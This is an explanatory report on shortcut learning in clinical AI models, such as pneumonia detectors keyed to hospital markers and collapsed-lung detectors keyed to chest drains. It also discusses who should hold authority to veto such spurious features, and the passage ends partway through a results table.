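# Who should hold authority to veto a clinical AI model's learned features

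## What a learned feature is and what it means to veto one

Clinical AI models estimate, from a patient's X-ray, scan or medical record, how likely it is that the patient has a disease or will soon develop one. Most learn to do this from past cases, and some of what they learn has nothing to do with disease. For instance, a pneumonia model may come to use the metal token that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of their X-rays. A feature veto is a binding decision that a model must stop relying on such a pattern, for all patients. Nobody has settled who may make that decision once a model is in use. In the United States, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it is unclear even who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong.

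### How a model comes to have features nobody chose

To train a pneumonia model, developers gather past X-rays and label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model is a network of adjustable numbers that turns an image into a score. The network used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) has 6,963,081 of these numbers. Training software compares the score with the label and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many thousands of images. No one tells the network to look at the lungs, and training keeps whatever pattern lowers the error. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not favor one feature over another if both lower the error equally well.

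In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed the effect in a toy example by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two, and the network learned to classify by position instead of shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the layout changed. No test on pictures from the original source could have exposed the mistake, because classifying those pictures by position or by shape gives the same answers.

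The metal token can work the same way as the corners. Zech and colleagues trained their model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, and from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. In data like these, any mark that identifies the hospital is a good predictor of pneumonia. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect the token. The token was also available to the pneumonia model, but the researchers did not isolate how much that model relied on it.

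A learned feature is a pattern in the input that a model has learned through training to detect and use, whether or not anyone chose it. A confounder is something that occurs with a disease in the data without being a sign of it, in this case the hospital. A spurious feature is a learned feature that tracks a confounder instead of the disease, and researchers call reliance on such features "shortcut learning". In a model that reads the token, the token detector is the spurious feature. The hospital can leave other traces in an image too. In the NIH images that Zech and colleagues examined, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Models that work from medical records can also learn spurious features. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, one sepsis model had picked up clinicians' suspicion of the disease instead of its physiology.

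Calling a feature spurious requires judgement. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) counts any feature that "a person would clearly rule out" as confounding. That test is enough for the token, but it is less help with the look of an image from a portable X-ray machine, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel. Zech and colleagues note that a model could score such images higher, do well at new hospitals too, and still be of little clinical use. Other cues are not obvious to people at all, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), so nobody can rule them out by eye.

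### Three measures of performance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The pneumonia model reached 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from its two training hospitals, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure overstates how well the model detects pneumonia, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

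Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. With the alarm set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, 27.9% of alarms were correct on the pooled images and 1.3% on images from an Indiana hospital network that were not used in training. Much of that drop occurred because only 1.0% of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a low positive predictive value alone is not evidence of a spurious feature.

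Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A model that detects drains can have high average accuracy and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who have no drain.

### Five powers over a model's results

An output override is a clinician's decision to disregard the model's result for one patient, which leaves the model unchanged. A radiologist who sees clear lungs behind a high score can report no pneumonia, but the model will still inflate the score of the next patient with a token. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. Clinicians often use overrides. In interviews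 for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians at one site said false alarms were so frequent that they overrode most if not all of the alerts that interrupted them, helpful or not.

Some models also allow a clinician to correct one intermediate finding. A concept bottleneck model first estimates findings that a radiologist would recognise, such as spiky edges on a lung nodule, and then computes the diagnosis from those findings. A clinician who disagrees about the edges can change that entry and have the model recompute the diagnosis, but the change applies only to that patient. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) simulated this in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* by replacing wrong findings with right ones while keeping the diagnosis step fixed. AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules, but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for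 breast masses. These are best cases, since the simulation supplied perfect corrections and a working clinician would not know in advance which entries were wrong. A correction can also make the prediction worse, so *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), an audit of such corrections, measures harm as well as gain.

Moving the alarm threshold affects everyone, but it is mainly a decision about workload. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of an imaginary 20-bed intensive care unit where a model scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and at a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of them are false alarms. A unit that will tolerate only two alerts a day must alert on no more than 1.7% of scores. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that the right setting depends on beds and staff as well as on the model.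 Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't change any scores, so an X-ray with the token still ranks above the same X-ray without it.

Switching the model off ends its reliance on the token, but also ends everything useful it does. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes the pause and argues that health systems using such alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them rapidly. The AI Act also provides for a stop button.

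A feature veto leaves the model running but changes what it computes. Once a veto on the token takes effect, an X-ray gets the same score with or without the token at every hospital that runs the corrected version. The model may still detect the token, because a veto, as this report uses the word, applies only to what a model relies on. Fel and colleagues distinguish this from what a model contains. In their example, a résumé-screening program may register an applicant's gender as long as the score does not depend on it. Article 14 does not give the human overseer the power to veto a feature.

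The technique alone does not always show whether someone is correcting a single case or vetoing a feature. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues describe ways to suppress a feature only under set conditions, partly because suppressing it everywhere can damage useful features too. For example, the method can suppress a feature when the model detects it in the image, or when an expert who has inspected the case triggers the suppression by hand. Triggering it by hand corrects only that case, but a standing rule that suppresses the feature for every patient whose X-ray shows the token is a veto.

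### The parties, and what each can see and change

Clinicians see the patient, the image and the score. They normally cannot see which features produced the score, because imaging models store information in a form "that clinicians cannot interrogate or verify" (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can inspect and label. Clinicians can change only the result for the patient in front of them.

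The deployer is the hospital or health system that runs the model on its patients. It can compare alarms with outcomes across thousands of cases, set thresholds where the product allows it, and switch the model off. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise deployers to set up a governance committee, validate each model on local patients and keep monitoring it. Deployers know mostly what the vendor discloses about how the model was made. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified records software in the United States have had to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known risks. A federal rule ends that duty on 28 December 2026, and hospitals that want the information will then have to require it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed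 when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

The developer, called the manufacturer in device law, is the company or group that builds the model. It holds the network and usually the training data, so it is ordinarily the only party that can carry out a veto. But having access to the network does not mean the developer understands it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning of these networks as obscure to both clinicians and developers. A developer needs special tools to find a spurious feature. It also lacks the clinician's view of the patient and may never have seen the hospital's token.

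Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), see the evidence that a manufacturer submits. They can allow a version of a model onto the market, refuse it or attach conditions, but they do not edit models. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision-support tools inside US records software fall outside the FDA's device review.

Professional bodies, such as medical associations and accreditors, set standards for people and institutions. The Joint Commission, for example, offers a voluntary certification in responsible AI use that covers a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*). An accreditor can therefore press a hospital to watch for spurious features without access to the model.

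Software has recently begun to do some of the judging. Fel and colleagues automated the identification of spurious features in a chest X-ray model, a task that otherwise takes experts' time. But an AI system holds no licence and cannot pay damages.

### The steps of authority

When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, nurses raised the problem and the institution acted on it. A veto divides further, because the party that spots a spurious feature can seldom remove it, and the party that removes it may need someone else's permission to install the result. Authority here means the right to take a given step, which is a different thing from the skill to take it well. For the token, the steps are these:

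- To propose a correction: to report that the model may be using the token, to someone who then has to look into it.
- To judge it: to decide whether the feature is spurious and whether the model should stop relying on it.
- To carry it out: to alter the model.
- To test it: to measure how the altered model performs, including on the patients it used to fail.
- To approve it: to give the permission, from the hospital or under the law, that the altered model needs before anyone uses it on patients.
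- To refuse or stop it: to keep the altered model out of a hospital, or to withdraw it after installation.
- To answer for it: to bear the legal and professional consequences if the correction, or the lack of one, harms a patient.

Technical work on the subject covers the first four. In Pahde and colleagues' procedure, developers reveal a suspect feature, build a representation of it inside the model, revise the model and evaluate it again. A footnote adds that a group of developers and domain experts should ideally do the judging. The procedure does not specify who approves the new model, who may turn it down or who answers for it.

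## How hospital markers and other confounders get into clinical models

Even without a programming error, a model can pick up a confounder if it occurs more often with the disease than without it in the training data and leaves a trace the network can detect. Ordinary hospital routines, such as marking X-rays, buying scanners and treating patients, leave these traces. Developers often create the association with disease when they decide whose data to combine.

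### What a marker alone can score

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. The pool contains 310 patients with pneumonia (300 from A and 10 from B) and 1,690 without it (700 from A and 990 from B). Now take a model that ignores the lungs and reads only the hospital's marker, giving every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low one. AUROC compares each patient who has pneumonia with each who does not, which makes 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 pairs:

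- In 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs, the sick patient is from A and the other is from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 700 = 7,000 pairs, it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 219,900 pairs, both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score. A tie counts as half.

AUROC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) ÷ 523,900 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5, the same as guessing. But it looks useful on the pooled data, where it catches 300 of the 310 pneumonia cases (97%) if every high score triggers an alarm. At a third hospital that doesn't use A's marker, it would never raise an alarm.

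The gain comes entirely from the difference in prevalence. If 15.5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the marker alone would score 0.5 on the pool too, and training would not favor it. A real network also learns from the lungs, and the marker adds to that.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues measured the effect on 158,323 X-rays. The model they trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.815 on images from the Indiana network, far below its inflated score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled images but no worse than its score within either hospital. Models trained at one hospital performed worse at the other. The NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Neither fell significantly at Indiana, but its 39 pneumonia cases were too few to detect a modest decline.

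The researchers isolated the cause in a second experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a model on each set. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. In the table below, the "hospital alone" column applies the two-hospital calculation to their rates, and the last two columns are their results.

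| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Model's AUROC, pooled test | Model's AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five models' ranking at Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking on the pooled test, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases.

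Using data from one hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the hospital's archive stored with inverted colors and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but by the same calculation, predicting it from the department alone would score only about 0.51, so a model would gain little from learning the difference. A model could gain much more at a hospital that used one scanner in intensive care and another in its outpatient clinic.

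These were research models that the team built to study the problem, and no hospital used them on patients.

### COVID-19 and the worst case

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few positive images. Many took them from a public collection of images gathered from scientific papers and websites, then added negative images from the older NIH dataset. Because all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another, a model that recognised only the source would score a perfect 1.0. This corresponds to prevalences of 100% and 0% in the two-hospital calculation.

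DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive and 112,120 negative images. They built a second from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting less confounding because the images came from a single region. Models trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset. DeGrave's 2024 thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, which includes a later version of the study, reports that the models scored 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which one they were trained on. Guessing would score 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over chance.

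To find out what the models were using, the team edited the images. X-rays carry a small letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The team swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

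The team considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, and the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The models made some use of the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

These were also research models, trained like published ones. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

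Who assembles the data seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four COVID-19 datasets for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. The search found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Even a carefully curated collection can still lead to shortcuts if a developer combines it with another. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive cases from BIMCV, where the search had found no such differences, and their negative cases from a different collection, and the models still learned shortcuts.

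### Chest drains and skin markings

Some confounders result from a decision a doctor has already made. A chest drain is one, because a patient gets it only after someone has diagnosed the collapsed lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a publicly available research model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The NIH labels did not record drains, so the radiologist labeled them in the test images. Of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, 80% also showed a drain.

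The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

A gap between subgroups does not prove that the model used the drain, since treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. In two datasets, models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed. The old labels still complicate the evaluation of newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that handle both images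 and text, notes that X-rays taken after treatment but still labeled positive affect how a model's detection rate should be interpreted. It therefore also required its main result to hold on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

Skin markings caused the only failure in this section that involved a product on sale. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a purple surgical pen before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin. They then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

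| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same each time, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the ink, which added 41 false alarms. The network did better on cropped images than on uncropped images of unmarked skin, so other things around the mole may also have misled it. The researchers suggested that the training images of melanomas may have contained more markings than those of benign moles. They advised keeping markings out of images meant for the network, which leaves the learned feature in place and makes clinicians responsible for working around it.

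### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The studies so far date mostly from 2018 to 2020, and their networks each learned a narrow task from labeled images. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, usually without diagnoses attached. In pathology, a foundation model turns a small patch of a stained tissue slide into a long list of numbers, and other developers train diagnostic models on those numbers. Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, so the numbers can reflect the hospital as well as the tissue.

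de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five sources. For each patch they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly. They then divided the number of neighbors with the same cancer type by the number from the same source. They call this ratio the robustness index, and a value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the representation more than the source does. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. From the numbers produced by another, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the source of a patch 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

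The signature also caused errors. The team built a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors. When it assigned the wrong type to a Phikon-v2 patch, the closest neighbor of that wrong type came from the same source as the patch more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

More recent models still have the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found shortcomings in all 20 foundation models they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier version of their study, reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 on their revised index, where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which uses a different measure, ranks 20 models in much the same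 order on three benchmarks, suggesting that the weakness depends more on the model than on the test images.

A foundation model may contain a hospital signature without any diagnosis relying on it. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested when diagnoses begin to rely on it. They trained diagnostic models on top of six foundation models, using slides from two hospitals at a time. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to the strongest possible. The test slides never had such a link. As the link in the training slides grew stronger, accuracy on the test slides fell in most cases, though two foundation models that had also learned from text held up well on breast cancer slides. The fall in accuracy also depended on how the diagnostic model combined the patches of each slide.

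Developers can weaken the hospital signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv used further training to raise the average robustness index of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87, and the models' performance on other tasks improved overall. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2 grouped lymph node patches from five Dutch hospitals by hospital. Afterwards it grouped them by whether they contained cancer, even though none of those hospitals had supplied images for the training. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a similar method brought models to around 0.9. A statistical correction called ComBat, which adjusts the numbers the network produces without changing the network, was less reliable. Carretero and colleagues found it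 lowered their combined score for accuracy and stability in 34 of 48 cases.

All of these tests used research datasets, so they do not show how often commercial diagnostic products rely on a hospital signature. They do complicate the question of who can carry out a veto, because the company that sells a diagnostic model may not have built the foundation model underneath it. The company can choose training data in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated, but it may need access to someone else's network to remove the signature itself.

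### Why testing at the training hospitals misses the fault

A test on new images from the training hospitals cannot expose a shortcut, and a model that uses the confounder even scores higher on it. In Zech and colleagues' experiment with five sets, a developer who relied on the pooled test would have picked the model that did worst at Indiana.

Testing within one hospital also fails to reveal a hospital marker, but for a different reason. If every X-ray at hospital A has the marker, it raises every patient's score and barely changes their ranking. The AUROC is then a fair measure of how well the model ranks patients at A, but it doesn't show how the model will perform at other hospitals. Testers can detect inflation in the pooled result by comparing it with each hospital's own result, as happened with the pneumonia model, if they know which hospital each image came from.

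Confounders that vary within a hospital need their own labels. Nobody could have calculated separate results for patients with and without drains until the radiologist had recorded the drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that the standard practice of splitting test cases by recorded attributes misses failures caused by image characteristics absent from the clinical records.

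Testing at an outside hospital helps, but a model can pass there and still be using a shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains may do well at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals not used in training. Even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore partly reflect shortcuts. For the same reason, a good result when a hospital validates a model on its own patients does not rule out a spurious feature.

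### When information about the site is legitimate

Using the hospital as a clue can make a model's predictions more accurate. In the two-hospital example, a patient at A is 30 times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient at B. If an X-ray from each hospital shows the same shadow, and that shadow is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, the probability of pneumonia is about 81% for the patient at A and 9% for the patient at B. A model that used only the pool's average rate of 15.5% would report 65% for both, which understates the risk at A and greatly overstates it at B. A veto on all information about the site could therefore make the model's probabilities less accurate.

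A developer could instead supply the local rate of pneumonia as an explicit input, which staff could check and update. A model that infers the rate from a metal token will keep using the old rate after the patient population changes, and will misapply it at any other hospital with a similar token.

The pneumonia rate in the data may also differ from the true rate. Zech and colleagues give two reasons for Mount Sinai's 34.2%. Most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so its patients really were sicker. But the labeling software also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A model that learned to score Mount Sinai patients higher would be using both the difference in illness and the effect of the labeling, and the researchers could not separate the two with their data. Someone who knew how the hospital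 wrote its reports could better judge how much of the difference was real.

Whether a model should use traces of a doctor's decision depends on what the model is for. A chest drain is good evidence that a patient has had a collapsed lung, just as an order for antibiotics, which one sepsis model used, is evidence that a doctor suspects infection. A researcher counting past cases in an archive could reasonably let a model use drains. In an emergency department, where the model needs to find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, relying on drains would lead it to miss them.

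## Finding a suspect feature and judging whether it is spurious

People found several shortcuts in clinical models, including the chest drains and Mount Sinai's inverted X-rays, by looking at images one at a time. This works only if the shortcut is visible and someone happens to look in the right place, so researchers have built tools that search a model for suspect features. When a tool finds one, someone still has to run an experiment to establish whether the model's predictions depend on it, and use medical judgement to decide whether it is a sign of the disease. Researchers have tried clinicians, mixed panels and AI systems as judges.

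### Heat maps

A heat map colors each part of an image by how strongly it affects the model's score. One way to make the map is to cover a small square of the X-ray, rerun the model, record how far the score moves, and repeat for every square. This needs only a model that accepts edited images, so a hospital could in principle do it. A faster way, which needs access to the network itself, is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the map highlights the corner with the metal token, the token is a suspect.

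Heat maps show where an important feature is but usually not what it is, as Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. A bright area over the lung could reflect the shape of a shadow, its texture or its size. Skin photographs are harder still because the signs dermatologists use often overlap or spread across the whole picture, as DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. A heat map can't separate a mole's color from its pattern, and if the model responds to the lighting, there is no single place to mark.

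### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a real image that shows what would have to be different for the model to give another score. Lang and colleagues, at Google, make them in four steps:

1. They train the model they want to study and check that it performs well, with an AUROC above about 0.8. A model that has learned little has little to show.
2. They train a second network, the generator, to redraw the images. Training penalises the generator if the redrawn image looks different from the original or if the first model scores it differently, so the generator has to preserve whatever the first model uses.
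3. The generator has many internal settings, each of which changes some aspect of the picture. Software turns each setting up and down on a large number of images and keeps the ones that most often shift the model's prediction by more than 0.15. It drops settings that push the prediction in inconsistent directions.
4. The software redraws images with one setting changed at a time, and people describe what they see changing.

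The team applied this method to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph. It recovered signs that doctors already know, such as an enlarged heart and particular types of cataract, which is some evidence that it works. It also found likely confounders. A model that predicts from an eye photograph whether a patient has low hemoglobin, the blood protein that carries oxygen, responded to eye makeup. A model that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal responded to the exposure of the image.

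The method can reveal only features that the generator can draw and people can describe. Even a simple description can go wrong. Lang and colleagues report that underexposure was associated with a prediction of "abnormal", but in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, a paper on the same project, Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) report that it was overexposure. Lang and colleagues treat all the method's findings as hypotheses for later research and say they did not design it to establish causes.

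### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike heat maps and counterfactual images, which start from the picture, a sparse autoencoder starts from the model's internal activity. RAD-DINO, for example, is a network for chest X-rays that represents its input as a list of 768 numbers. Each number usually reflects a mixture of things, so nobody can interpret it on its own. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder to convert the list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and to rebuild the original numbers from those few. Fel and colleagues used 12,288 features with 64 active at a time. This limit tends to make each feature correspond to something recognisable, such as a tube crossing the lung. To name a feature, researchers collect the images in which it is most active, mark where it appears, and have a person or an AI model write a short description.

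The descriptions may be wrong, and so far AI models have done most of the checking. Wesp and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images and took the 100 most coherent features from each of two imaging models. An AI model wrote a description of each feature, and a separate copy of that AI model then tried to match the feature's images to the right description out of five. It succeeded for 70 features from one imaging model and 83 from the other, where guessing would have given about 20. The researchers call expert evaluation a key next step. Their dataset also had no diseased patients, so the test gives little evidence about whether such descriptions can distinguish a sign of disease from a confounder.

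An accurate reconstruction is also not enough to trust the features. Wesp and colleagues also tried a network with random weights. Some of their autoencoders reconstructed this untrained network's numbers almost as accurately as a trained network's, even though the untrained network's numbers contained much less usable information about anatomy.

### The attention head that picks out corner text

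Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component that responds to text in the corner of X-rays, but their evidence that diagnoses depend on it is weak. They studied a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into small square patches, 196 in this case. Each of the network's 144 attention heads assigns every patch a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that patch. On the first X-ray they examined, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner, where someone had stamped "D CLINO". An even spread would have put about 0.5% on each patch.

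The researchers then ran 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the network. They counted the head as corner-reading on an image if its average weight on the top left corner was more than twice its average weight on the center, which was true of 123 images (62%). When they painted over the corner with matching background texture, the weight on the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77. The head behaved the same way on 79% of 200 NIH images, and the researchers found similar heads in two other transformers.

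This is good evidence that the head responds to corner text, but not that it learned a shortcut. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and had been given no diagnoses, so the head could not have learned that a hospital's stamp predicts disease. It seems to respond to sharp local contrast, which text has, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi call it a "corner-contrast detector". When they then trained the whole network on X-rays, the head still favored the corner in 121 of the 123 images, but that training used only 200 images.

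To find out whether the head affects diagnoses, the researchers switched it off in a separate classifier that another developer had trained on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. If diagnoses depended on the corner text, switching off the head should have changed them more often in the 123 corner-reading images than in the other 77. They repeated the test with three heads switched off.

| Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, corner-reading images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value |
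|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Three | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between the groups if there were no real difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference, so neither test found an effect specific to corner text. Testing a second classifier didn't reveal one either (p=0.435).

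Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the corner text in many places, so other parts make up for the missing heads. Transformers do often store information redundantly, but a classifier that ignores corner text would produce the same table. If Muhumuza and Kalenzi are right, tests of a model's outputs cannot detect the problem, and it could surface when a hospital with different stamps installs the model.

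The researchers argue that the test with three heads rules out this simpler explanation because it changed more diagnoses than the test with one. But the extra changes were just as common in images where the head had not favored the corner, as one would expect from disabling any working part of a network. The evidence linking the two additional heads to corner text is also weak. The researchers picked them for their concentrated attention, yet neither put more than about 9% of its weight on any one patch, which the paper describes as comparable to many unfocused heads.

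A more direct experiment would paint out the text and check whether the classifier's diagnosis changes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted out the text in all 200 images but report only the effect on the attention weights. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee ran a similar experiment on their COVID-19 models, swapping the side markers between images, the predictions changed dramatically. Without such a result for Muhumuza and Kalenzi's classifier, the simpler explanation fits the evidence better. A small effect could still have escaped notice, since switching off the first head changed only ten diagnoses in all.

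The finding is therefore a good reason to propose an investigation but a poor basis for a veto. A veto would also have side effects, since switching off the three heads changed the diagnosis in about one image in ten, with no sign that the changes were related to corner text.

### Clinicians reading heat maps

Some regulators have hoped that clinicians would catch a model's bad reasoning if they could see an explanation of it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic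 obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease).

The clinicians judged two cases without AI, to set a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how a biased model's heat maps could highlight the bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs.

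Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
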